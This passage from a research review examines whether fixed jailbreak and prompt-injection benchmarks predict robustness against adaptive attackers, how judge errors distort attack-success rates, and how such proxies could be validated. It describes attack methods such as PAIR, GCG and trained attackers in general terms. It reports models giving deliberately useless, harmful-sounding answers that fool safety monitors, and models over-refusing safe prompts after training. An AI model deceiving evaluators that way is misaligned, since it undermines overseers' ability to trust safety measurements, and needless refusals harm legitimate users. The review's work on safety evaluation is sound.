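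## What happened to jailbreak metrics when models were trained to resist attacks

Hardly anyone has lowered an easy-to-run jailbreak score in several different ways and measured a strong attacker's success each time. Several 2026 papers come close by training models to resist attacks, then testing them with both a fixed set of jailbreaks and an attacker that adapts to the trained model. The ASR on the fixed set is the proxy S, and the adaptive attacker's ASR is the target Y. The training prompts often resemble the fixed set, so the experiments also show what can happen when training acts directly on a proxy.

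These experiments can have two outcomes besides empty gains and bypasses. If S and Y both fall, the prediction from S was valid. If several trained models score near zero on S but still differ on Y, S has lost the resolution needed to tell them apart.

### Equal on the fixed test, unequal under attack

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to treat a jailbreak like the plain request inside it. Both start with a harmful request that the model already refuses and a jailbreak that disguises it. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model writes its refusal to the plain request in advance, then learns to reproduce that refusal when it receives the jailbreak. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model trains on its current answers to the jailbreak.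 A frozen copy of the model, which sees the plain request instead of the jailbreak, scores each word of an answer by how likely the copy would be to write it, and training moves the model toward the copy.

The training data paired 100 harmful requests with jailbreaks, mostly from PAIR. The fixed test used one jailbreak of the same style for each of 100 other requests, so it measured whether the training carried over to new requests but not to new styles of attack. For the strong test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model on 15 requests, then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. A request counted as broken if any attempt worked.

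| Model | Training | ASR, fixed jailbreaks | ASR, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 32% | 95% |
| | BCT | 0% | 12% or 17% |
| | OPCT | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 38% | 100% |
| | BCT | 4% | 4% or 12% |
| | OPCT | 0% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36% | 94% |
| | BCT | 0% | 0% |
| | OPCT | 1% | 0% |

Two cells hold two figures because the paper's main text gives lower values than an appendix table. The averages for BCT also differ. The abstract implies an ASR of 13%, the main text gives 5%, and the appendix figures average 10%. The per-model figures are a better guide, and in both versions OPCT did better than BCT on the two Qwen models. On Qwen3 8B, though, the main text's 4% and 1% amount to about three requests and one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only the Qwen3 4B result is reliable in both versions.

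The fixed test correctly showed that training helped, since all six training runs lowered both scores by a wide margin. It was of little use for choosing between BCT and OPCT, which tied at zero on Qwen3 4B and differed by about four requests out of a hundred on Qwen3 8B. The circuit-breaker checkpoints that Beyer and colleagues tested were easier to rank because they varied from barely trained to heavily trained.

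The attacker's skill may explain less of the gap between the two tests than it seems to. The fixed test allowed one attempt per request and the trained attacker had 40, a mismatch of the kind that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. If every jailbreak had a 0.5% chance of working on a BCT model, independently of the others, the model would resist all of about 100 fixed jailbreaks roughly 60% of the time, yet an attacker with 40 attempts per request would break 18% of requests without adapting. A fixed test with 40 jailbreaks per request would have shown how much of the difference comes from adaptation, but Han and colleagues didn't run one.

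With enough attempts, testers can distinguish models even when attack success rates are very close to zero. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent 46,956 prompts built from fixed templates to each of two Anthropic models. Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers (0.17%) and Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%). An adaptive search also succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 (8.5%) than against Fable 5 (5.0%). A test with only 300 of the fixed prompts per model would probably have found no harmful answers from either.

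Strong tests can fail to distinguish between vulnerable models because nearly every attack succeeds. In Han and colleagues' study, the models that had not been trained to resist attacks all scored between 94% and 100% against the trained attacker, so these scores could hardly be used to rank them. Kapoor and colleagues had a similar result with 18 jailbreak templates, which reached a 100% attack success rate on three of their four models.

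### Ten more trained models

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), a team that overlaps with Han's, ran the same kind of comparison on five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They compared BCT, which trains the model's words, with activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activity on a jailbreak to match its activity on the plain request just before the answer begins.

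| Model | Fixed: untrained | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: BCT | Attacker: untrained | Attacker: ACT | Attacker: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12% | 5% | 0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63% | 2% | 51% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74% | 11% | 14% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 1% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

All ten training runs lowered both scores, so S again predicted the direction of the change in Y, but it predicted the size poorly. The correlation between the fall in S and the fall in Y, calculated from these figures, is −0.35, so larger improvements on the fixed test went, if anything, with smaller improvements against the attacker. This is mainly because the untrained models started with very different values of S. On gpt-oss-20b, S could fall by no more than 12 points, while Y fell by 93. On Gemma 4,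 S fell by about 60 points with either method, but Y fell by only 55 with ACT and 31 with BCT.

Scores after training are more informative than changes in scores. Across the ten trained models, S and Y have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. These models come from five starting models, so they are not ten independent cases. The difference still matters for the methods in the earlier sections, which relate changes in S to changes in Y. When researchers pool results from different starting models, a change in percentage points depends heavily on each model's starting score.

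Comparing the two methods on the same starting model avoids that problem. On Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 4, the method with the lower S also had the lower Y, although the gap in S on Gemma 4 was small enough to be chance. On gpt-oss-20b, the methods tied against the attacker. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT scored 0% on the fixed test and ACT scored 1%, a difference of one request, but the attacker succeeded on 15% of requests against BCT and none against ACT.

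That 15% combines a 67% success rate on the 15 requests the attacker had practiced on with a 6% rate on the 85 it had not. A real attacker can practice on the request they care about, so the higher rate may be closer to the real danger, though 15 requests are too few to measure it precisely. Han and colleagues' figures cover only requests the attacker had not practiced on.

Both papers test BCT on Qwen3 8B, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 4% or 12% in one and 30% in the other. The judges score answers from 0 to 1, but Shah and colleagues count an answer as harmful at 0.5 or above, while Han and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75, so the absolute rates are not comparable between the two papers.

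### The same training against prompt injection

Shah and colleagues also used ACT and BCT to defend models against prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. The strong test again used an attacker trained against each model, this time with eight tries per case.

| Model | Training | ASR, fixed injections | ASR, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 65% | 96% |
| | ACT | 1% | 59% |
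| | BCT | 3% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 77% | 100% |
| | ACT | 2% | 96% |
| | BCT | 3% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 80% | 100% |
| | ACT | 39% | 37% |
| | BCT | 28% | 57% |

On Qwen3 8B, BCT cut the success of fixed injections by 62 points but the trained attacker's success by only 2. Both methods did about as badly on Gemma 4, where the attacker succeeded 100% of the time with either method, according to another table in the paper. These are the clearest cases in the recent experiments of better scores on a fixed test without better resistance to a trained attacker. Yet the same two methods gave Gemma a real but partial improvement against jailbreaks. Evidence that a fixed test is valid for one threat apparently doesn't carry over to another, even with the same model and training method.

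"Empty" here means empty for an attacker with eight tries. If BCT had lowered the chance of success on each try from 90% to 30%, an attacker with eight independent tries would still succeed 94% of the time. The published rate would not show the large benefit against someone who tries once.

On gpt-oss-20b, the fixed test ranked the two methods wrongly: BCT did better than ACT against fixed injections but worse against the trained attacker, where the 20-point gap is too large to put down to chance. Either BCT taught the model something specific to the fixed injections, or ACT gave protection that they don't measure. An experiment on jailbreaks makes the second explanation plausible. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's written reasoning with reasoning that favored the harmful request. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the five BCT models complied,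 a difference that an ordinary fixed test would not reveal.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported a smaller loss of robustness. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defenses that did best on fixed injections. These attacks required too many resources to run on every case, so the researchers ran them on 40 cases per model, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them. The 50% figure is therefore probably higher than the rate across all cases.

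### Twelve defenses with low published scores

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Defenses with rates above 90% did little to stop these attacks. They can't have lowered the rate by more than 10 percentage points, because the undefended rate was at most 100%.

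The way the defenses were selected limits what else the study can show. Nasr and colleagues chose them to cover a range of techniques, not as a random sample, so the result doesn't estimate how often defenses fail. Researchers also tend to publish defenses because they did well on a fixed test. A defense that scored poorly on a fixed test but held up well under adaptive attack would be unlikely to be included, so the sample could contain many defenses that the fixed test overrated and almost none that it underrated. And since most of the original scores were near zero, S varies too little to tell whether a lower S goes with a lower Y.

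The finding does show that a near-zero score on a fixed test is not enough to establish robustness. The 12 defenses include circuit breakers, and in Beyer and colleagues' checkpoint study, that method's results on cheap tests and a six-attack ensemble had improved together. A cheap test can predict robustness to that ensemble and still fail to predict robustness to an attack designed around the defense. Han's and Shah's attackers were also more limited, since each was a small model trained by one standard recipe. Their low rates for ACT and OPCT may not hold against a more determined attacker.

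### A guard model on public and new prompts

Guard models are classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. One possible explanation is contamination, meaning the developers trained the guard on the public prompts or very similar ones.

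Accuracy counts both safe and harmful prompts, and the two sets mix them differently. About 500 of the public prompts are safe, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores much higher on the public set. This difference accounts for all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop in accuracy, from 51% to 25%. Young's totals imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones, so the share it caught did fall, by 54 to 62 points.

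Contamination may not explain the worse results on the new prompts. Many of them are phrased as business or research questions, whereas the harmful public prompts tend to be open about their purpose. Young's example from the new set is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering, which a guard might reasonably allow. Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges that this may have favored styles expected to succeed. A guard that had never seen the public prompts could do just as badly on the new ones because they are harder or because the right answer is less clear.

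A better test would use fresh prompts in the same open style as the public ones. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the difficulty of Young's new prompts would explain the gap. If it dropped sharply, memorization or a narrow fit to the public datasets would be more likely. Young says the present data can't prove contamination. Whatever the cause of the gap, a developer could not have predicted from the public score how the guard would handle the new prompts, and the guard with the best public score ranked fifth on the new set.

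### When the improvement carried over

Some defenses have worked nearly as well against optimized attacks as against fixed ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a gate that detects harmful requests while the model is running and pushes its internal activity toward refusal. The gate cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 98.2% to 3.3%, and of an optimized attack from 97.5% to 6.5%. Under a rival method, the optimized attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The gate doesn't change the model's weights, so these results are evidence about a runtime defense rather than about training. The evidence is also stronger if the attack was optimized against the gated model than if it was optimized against the original model and reused.

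Training on the plain harmful requests used in direct prompting can also help against jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a model to adjust selected attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a prompt influence each other. After training on plain requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% after training that also included two families of jailbreaks. The model evidently learned more than to refuse plain wording. But the experiment varied the training data and not the attacker's effort, so it doesn't show how the defense would fare against someone who adapts to it.

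Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to simple rewordings because training reduces failures on its own examples, which cover too little of what people might write. They therefore generate a much wider variety of training prompts. In *CHASE* (2026), training against attacks that another model had discovered gave broader robustness than training against fixed templates, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' explanation.

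### Sorting the cases

Most of these cases fit one of the four outcomes, but more data could change how some are classified. For example, two methods may both score zero on the fixed test but differ under attack. A much longer fixed test might separate them, which would make this a case of lost resolution. If they still tied after thousands of prompts, it would be a bypass.

| Case | Outcome | Main doubt |
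|---|---|---|
| Any of the three methods against no training, on jailbreaks (Han and colleagues, Shah and colleagues) | Valid prediction of direction | A stronger attacker might undo some of the gains |
| BCT against OPCT on Qwen3 4B | Lost resolution | Could be a bypass |
| BCT against ACT on Phi-4-reasoning | Lost resolution | Most of the broken requests were ones the attacker had practiced on |
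| BCT on Qwen3 8B and both methods on Gemma 4, on injections | Empty gain | Eight tries may hide a benefit against a single try |
| ACT against BCT on gpt-oss-20b, on injections | Possible bypass | BCT's lead on the fixed test may be an empty gain instead |
| Most of the 12 defenses (Nasr and colleagues) | Empty gain | Not a random sample |
| Qwen3Guard (Young) | Possible empty gain | No version from before training to compare |
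| The gate that steers toward refusal | Valid prediction | One kind of optimized attack |

The clearest example of a harmful bypass is still the safety training that made Qwen3 4B more vulnerable to GCG. None of the newer studies reports training that made a model easier to attack, but few of them test for it. When a model already fails on 94% to 100% of requests before the training, its failure rate can barely rise.

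### Refusing more

A model can lower S and Y together by refusing more of everything, including safe requests. It then does resist attackers better, but ASR cannot show the loss of usefulness, because testers calculate it from harmful requests alone. gpt-oss-20b trained with BCT is an extreme example. Han and colleagues' trained attacker never broke it, but its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 91% to 7%. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options, it scored 3.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to answer. The same model trained with OPCT also had an ASR of zero under attack, and it still scored 88% on the mathematics problems.

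Franco's study separates declining to reply from other kinds of resistance. Under two families of attack, Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91% of prompts and Fable 5 for 56%. A judge can't score an empty reply as harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the prompts for which the model returned text.

| Attack | Model | ASR, all prompts | ASR, prompts with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% |
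| | Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| One-shot persuasion | Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| | Fable 5 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search comes largely from replying less often, but that its advantage against persuasion is real. The conclusion about persuasion seems sound, but the one about search needs an extra assumption because the two models replied to different prompts. If Fable 5 returned empty replies only to prompts it would otherwise have refused in words, its attack success rate would be 5.0% even if it always replied, and it really would be harder to break than Opus 4.8. Comparing treated and untreated patients whose proxy values match after treatment raises the same problem.

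An attacker who gets an empty reply has also failed, so the lower overall rate is a benefit. Franco sent only harmful requests, so it remains unclear how often Fable 5 returns empty replies to legitimate ones.

Other studies have directly measured the increase in refusals of safe prompts. *TRACE* (2026) is a training method against multi-turn attacks, with an adjustable strength. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising the strength cut the average ASR from 31% to 24%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 12% to 48%, compared with 5% for the original model. The CHASE model refused more than 70% of safe prompts in some categories, including figurative language and games or stories. Many jailbreaks use these framings, so the model had apparently learned to reject the framing along with the attack.

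This trade-off does not show up in a comparison of existing models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often 21 models refused safe prompts and how often they answered harmful ones. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40. Even a true value of zero would be compatible with the TRACE result, because models from different developers differ in much more than the strength of their safety training. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that the same defense can cause many needless refusals on one model and few on another, so a developer has to measure needless refusals on the specific model being defended.

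Counting resistance and usefulness together can change which method looks better. In their injection tests on gpt-oss-20b, Shah and colleagues also recorded whether the model ignored the injected instruction and finished the user's task in at least one of eight tries. ACT had a lower attack success rate than BCT, but the model trained with BCT did both in 69% of cases, compared with 40% for ACT and 40% for the untrained model.

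TRACE resisted attacks better than a rival method, W-DOOR, when the two refused safe prompts at similar rates. At its weakest setting, TRACE refused 12.2% of safe prompts and had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 31%, while W-DOOR refused 11.8% and had an average ASR of 59%. Extra caution toward safe prompts can't explain a difference that large.

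## When training changes the judge's errors

Developers usually use an automatic judge to score both the cheap test (S) and the strong attack (Y). Safety training can change how a model's answers read, for instance by adding warnings, and the judge may then make more mistakes on the new answers than on the old ones. The measured attack success rate (ASR) can therefore change even if the model gives the same number of harmful answers.

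### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labeled as well. If p is the true share of harmful answers, then

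measured ASR = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the harm the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a true rate of 30%, the measured ASR is 27% + 3.5%, or 30.5%. This is close to the true rate only because the missed harm (3%) and the false alarms (3.5%) nearly cancel.

The same judge can distort S and Y differently. If 2% of answers on the test used for S are harmful, this judge would flag 6.7% of answers, and almost three-quarters of those flags would be false alarms. Under a strong attack that succeeds 70% of the time, it would flag 64.5% of answers, and only about 2% of those flags would be false. Specificity therefore matters most for S, while sensitivity matters most for Y.

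### Equal and unequal accuracy

Schultzberg works out what judge errors do to a treatment effect. Let J stand for sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The formula above then becomes

measured ASR = J × p + (1 − specificity)

If the judge is equally accurate before and after training, the last term cancels when the developer subtracts one ASR from the other:

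measured change = J × true change

With a J of 0.85, a true fall of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points. The measured direction is right as long as J is above zero. If J is the same for every training change, all the effects shrink by the same factor and the trial-level R² stays the same. If J varies from one training change to the next for unrelated reasons, perhaps because the developer switched judges, R² will look lower than it is.

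Training can also change the judge's accuracy. If sensitivity changes by a and specificity by b, subtracting the two ASRs gives

measured change = J × true change + a × p − b × (1 − p)

Here J is the value before training and p is the true rate afterward. The last two terms are a bias. Unlike sampling noise, they don't shrink as the developer adds requests.

In Schultzberg's chatbot example, the judge looks for good answers instead of harmful ones. An update raises the true share of good answers by 2.0 points, to 65%. The judge starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, but its sensitivity is 3 points lower for answers in the new version's style. The measured share of good answers therefore changes by (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65, or −0.25 points, even though the true share rose.

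Testing on more tasks makes this error more likely. For a true gain of 1.6 points and the same loss of sensitivity, Schultzberg calculates that a test with 1,000 tasks per version shows a decline 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks per version, it would show a decline about 99% of the time.

In jailbreak testing, a model looks safer when the judge becomes less sensitive. For example, this would happen if the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.60 while its specificity stayed at 0.95 and 30% of answers were harmful both before and after training.

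| | Harmful answers flagged | False alarms | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| After training | 18% | 3.5% | 21.5% |

The developer sees a 9-point improvement that doesn't exist. A 30-point loss of sensitivity is large but plausible. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that minor changes that left the harm unchanged, such as a different style, raised a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 points. An increase of that size would produce 7.2 of the 9 points.

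The judge's sensitivity can also fall without any change in style. If training removes the most blatant harmful answers first, those that remain will be subtler, and the judge will miss a larger share of them.

Judges can also overestimate attack success. For a model with circuit breaker training, *All You need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports an ASR of 36.7% based on a judge's labels and 11.7% based on human labels. It also reports that some judges rate the gibberish such a model produces as harmful.

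### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check on jailbreak judges so far. The researchers attacked four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, with 100 harmful requests and five methods, including GCG, PAIR and repeated direct prompting. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people labeled 6,642 of those it flagged on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Answers labeled 3 or higher counted as harmful.

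The researchers compared four other judges with these labels, using a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each model and attack. The judges' average accuracy, which the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another, was little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Moving the threshold for flagging an answer didn't help. On Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

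Judge accuracy also differed between the models being tested, which biases comparisons between them. The HarmBench judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct prompts and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The paper reports the harmful answers as "1437, 78%" and the harmless ones as "5205, 22%", but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages must be swapped, not the counts, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls with each step from 1 to 5. The three highest scores, which count as harmful, therefore can't make up more than 60% of the answers. Only about 22% of the labeled answers were harmful, even though StrongREJECT had flagged them all.

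False alarms distort ASR most when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request, had the highest judged ASR in one of the audit's comparisons but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Beyer and colleagues' ensemble uses 727 prompts per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, it would have a 52% chance of flagging at least one of 727 harmless answers.

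Agreement among judges was a poor predictor of whether they were right. For several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

"Near chance" describes only the hard cases. The labeled set leaves out everything StrongREJECT passed, including most plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong. If one answer in ten is a hard case, and a judge gets 55% of the hard cases and 99% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is about 95%. That may be why earlier validation studies reported high agreement with people, but the hard cases largely determine the ASR.

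Because of the same screening, the audit could not measure how often StrongREJECT missed harmful answers, but other studies did find misses. Timm and colleagues had reviewers relabel every answer on which their judge and the original human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers confirmed 58 missed jailbreaks and only 8 false alarms, the opposite of the audit's pattern. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. General chat models used as judges tended instead to miss harmful answers, and the share they caught varied widely.

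Schwinn and colleagues also didn't test any models with defense training. Their results show that a judge's accuracy can differ between models, but they don't show how much a round of safety training changes it. They suspect that circuit breakers would make judging even harder.

### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

The audit's labelers counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, whether or not its instructions would work. A developer who cares about real damage would want to separate instructions that work from those that don't, and judges are bad at that. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-only monitor the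 researchers tested. How often models did this varied unpredictably, even within one model family, and more capable models did it more convincingly.

Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity did detect the fake answers. The researchers tested these classifiers on tasks with verifiable results. Verifiable results matter because a person without expertise might also miss a subtle error in a chemical procedure, so ordinary human labels would not fix the problem.

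Developers can also train for this behavior on purpose. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 5,000 answers that look harmful to most judges but are useless. One answer, a guide to writing hate mail, begins with finding invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four judges classified it as harmful, but a human did not. The team then trained models to prefer such answers whenever the models' defenses fail. Attacks on the trained Qwen3 8B succeeded less often, and human annotators found the remaining answers less actionable.

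Judged ASR would understate the benefit of such training, and could even rise when the true rate falls. In the earlier example with a true rate of 30%, suppose training replaces half the harmful answers with useless ones that the judge always flags. The true rate drops to 15%, but the measured ASR rises from 30.5% to 32%. Specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.78 because the judge now wrongly flags many more harmless answers.

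### One judge for both tests

These errors are especially misleading when the same judge scores S and Y, because a change in style can move both scores together. In the invented example below, the true S is 20% and the true Y is 80%. Each of four training changes makes harmful answers harder for the judge to recognize without changing the true S or Y.

| Training change | Loss of sensitivity | Fall in measured S | Fall in measured Y |
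|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| B | 10 points | 2 points | 8 points |
| C | 20 points | 4 points | 16 points |
| D | 30 points | 6 points | 24 points |

The four changes together prevented no harmful answers, yet the proxy metric looks perfect. The measured effects lie exactly on a line through zero, so the trial-level R² is 1 and the surrogate threshold effect is zero.

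Real data would mix such errors with real effects. In Schultzberg's simulations, correlated errors inflated R² and led to worse decisions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, 31% of changes passed the threshold for release without a further test, up from 15%. Of the changes that passed, 12% brought no benefit, up from 5% and above the 10% limit the rule was supposed to guarantee. Schultzberg's correction for noise doesn't help, because it assumes that errors in S and Y are unrelated.

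Using a different judge for each test helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. In the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, one judge's accuracy was 54% overall but only 17% on answers that all the other judges got wrong. For the same reason, when Beyer and colleagues required two classifiers to agree, this removed the false alarms that only one classifier raised but not those that both raised.

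### Labeling answers from both versions

If people label a sample of answers, the developer can estimate sensitivity and specificity and solve the first formula for the true rate:

true ASR = (measured ASR + specificity − 1) / J

Developers have to label answers from the model both before and after training. In the example where sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.60, J is 0.85 before training and 0.55 after. The corrected rates are 0.255 / 0.85 and 0.165 / 0.55, both 30%, so the false improvement disappears. A developer who labeled only the original model's answers would divide by 0.85 both times and get 19.4% for the trained model. The correction would then increase the false improvement from 9 points to almost 11.

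*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same thing with real data, though from exam questions rather than jailbreaks. A judge graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing whether they matched the answer key. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
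| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Separate labels removed the confident wrong answer, but dividing by a J close to zero made the estimate useless. PPI++ avoids that division. For each model, it starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

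estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

PPI++ shrinks the weight λ toward zero when the judge is uninformative, which leaves the estimate from human labels alone. In this case PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but made it three times too large. Fiedler advises drawing a weaker conclusion when J is low, instead of looking for a better formula.

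To measure the judge's sensitivity, a developer has to label some of the answers that the judge passed, which the March audit did not do. This need not take many labels. In the jailbreak example, about 4% of the passed answers are harmful before training and 15% after. A sample of 200 passed answers from each version of the model would contain roughly 9 and 31 harmful ones, enough to show that the judge has become less sensitive. Because the judge's accuracy also varies with the attack, the developer needs separate samples from the cheap test and the strong one. The labelers should not know which version produced an answer.

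*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* includes a small check of this kind for its runtime gate. On one model and attack, human raters judged all 20 sampled answers from the undefended model harmful, and none of the 18 from the defended model. The defended model's true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 15%, but judge error can't explain a difference that large.

Without labels from both versions, a developer can only assume a limit on how much the judge's accuracy changed. Schultzberg shows that if sensitivity and specificity each changed by at most a given number of points, the measured change differs from J × the true change by no more than that number. If the measured ASR fell by 9 points and J is 0.85, a limit of 5 points means the true ASR fell by between 4.7 and 16.5 points. With a limit of 10 points, the true ASR may have risen.

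## Evidence that would validate a robustness proxy and keep it valid

Nobody seems to have tested a cheap jailbreak metric across many separate training changes, or compared changes made without the metric to changes made by training on it. Ulurmak and Kurban leave a related question for future work, which is whether robust safety changes along with the optimized score as researchers apply more reinforcement learning to one fixed model family. This section therefore proposes a study design. Most of its parts come from medical trials or from AI studies that tried them one at a time.

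### Three levels of evidence

In health technology assessment, agencies in many countries decide whether the health system should pay for a new treatment. Taylor and colleagues describe the three levels of evidence these agencies use to judge a surrogate endpoint, with level 1 the strongest.

| Level | Evidence in medicine | Equivalent for a jailbreak metric |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The surrogate plausibly lies on the path from the disease to the outcome | A reason to think that whatever lowers S also helps against strong attacks |
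| 2 | Patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes | Models or requests with a lower S have a lower Y |
| 1 | In randomized trials, effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome | Across training changes, ΔS predicts ΔY |

Jailbreak metrics have some support at level 3, since a model that recognizes harmful requests in general should refuse both plain and disguised ones. Beyer and colleagues' rankings of 33 models are good level 2 evidence. The level 1 evidence consists of only a couple of dozen training runs, which used different starting models, judges and attackers.

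Level 1 evidence applies only to a narrow setting. Taylor and colleagues explain that the trials should match the intended use in disease, stage of treatment, class of drug and comparison treatment, and that evidence from another setting may not count as level 1. For a jailbreak metric, the training method, starting model and attacker should match.

The levels also don't specify how strong the association has to be, and Taylor and colleagues found no international agreement on this. In an earlier analysis of nine agencies, 61 of 291 assessments relied on surrogates, and the agencies handled the evidence inconsistently. A developer would have to choose a standard too, and should do so before seeing any results.

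### Choosing the training changes

The developer would first list the intervention classes, for example refusal training on plain requests, adversarial training, circuit breakers, and training for helpfulness alone. Fixing the classes in advance matters because pooling them can create a relation between ΔS and ΔY that exists in none of them. Including changes likely to weaken the model widens the range of ΔS, which makes its relation to ΔY easier to measure.

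Within each class, the changes should differ in their data, their strength and the attacks they train against. Ten checkpoints from one run would count as one intervention. The developer should also repeat some of the changes, perhaps a fifth, with different random seeds to see how much robustness varies between runs of the same recipe. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) averaged its results over three seeds. Repeated runs of a change should also count as one intervention, but they give a better estimate of its effect.

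### Measuring S and Y separately

For each change, the developer would measure S and Y on different requests that cover the same kinds of harm. The strong attacker would start from scratch against every model, with the same budget each time.

The choice of judge needs similar care. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) concludes that this choice affects how much robustness researchers credit to a defense. *Safety Training May Persist* used two judges and scored each trained model with the judge not used in its training. This guards against rewarding a model for learning one judge's quirks, but not against mistakes that both judges make.

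People would therefore label the models' answers on both tests, before and after training. Maple and colleagues found that their human labels varied more with the model than with the labeler, so the sample should cover many models. Nine people labeled the same 40 answers, with a reliability of 0.88 on whether an answer was a violation but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scores used to reach that verdict, so a yes-or-no label may be safer.

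*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that when an attack makes many attempts, a single answer flagged by the judge is weak evidence of a real jailbreak. People should therefore check several flagged answers before counting the request as broken.

The developer also has to measure refusals of safe requests and performance on ordinary tasks, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on both S and Y.

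### Predicting a class left out of the fit

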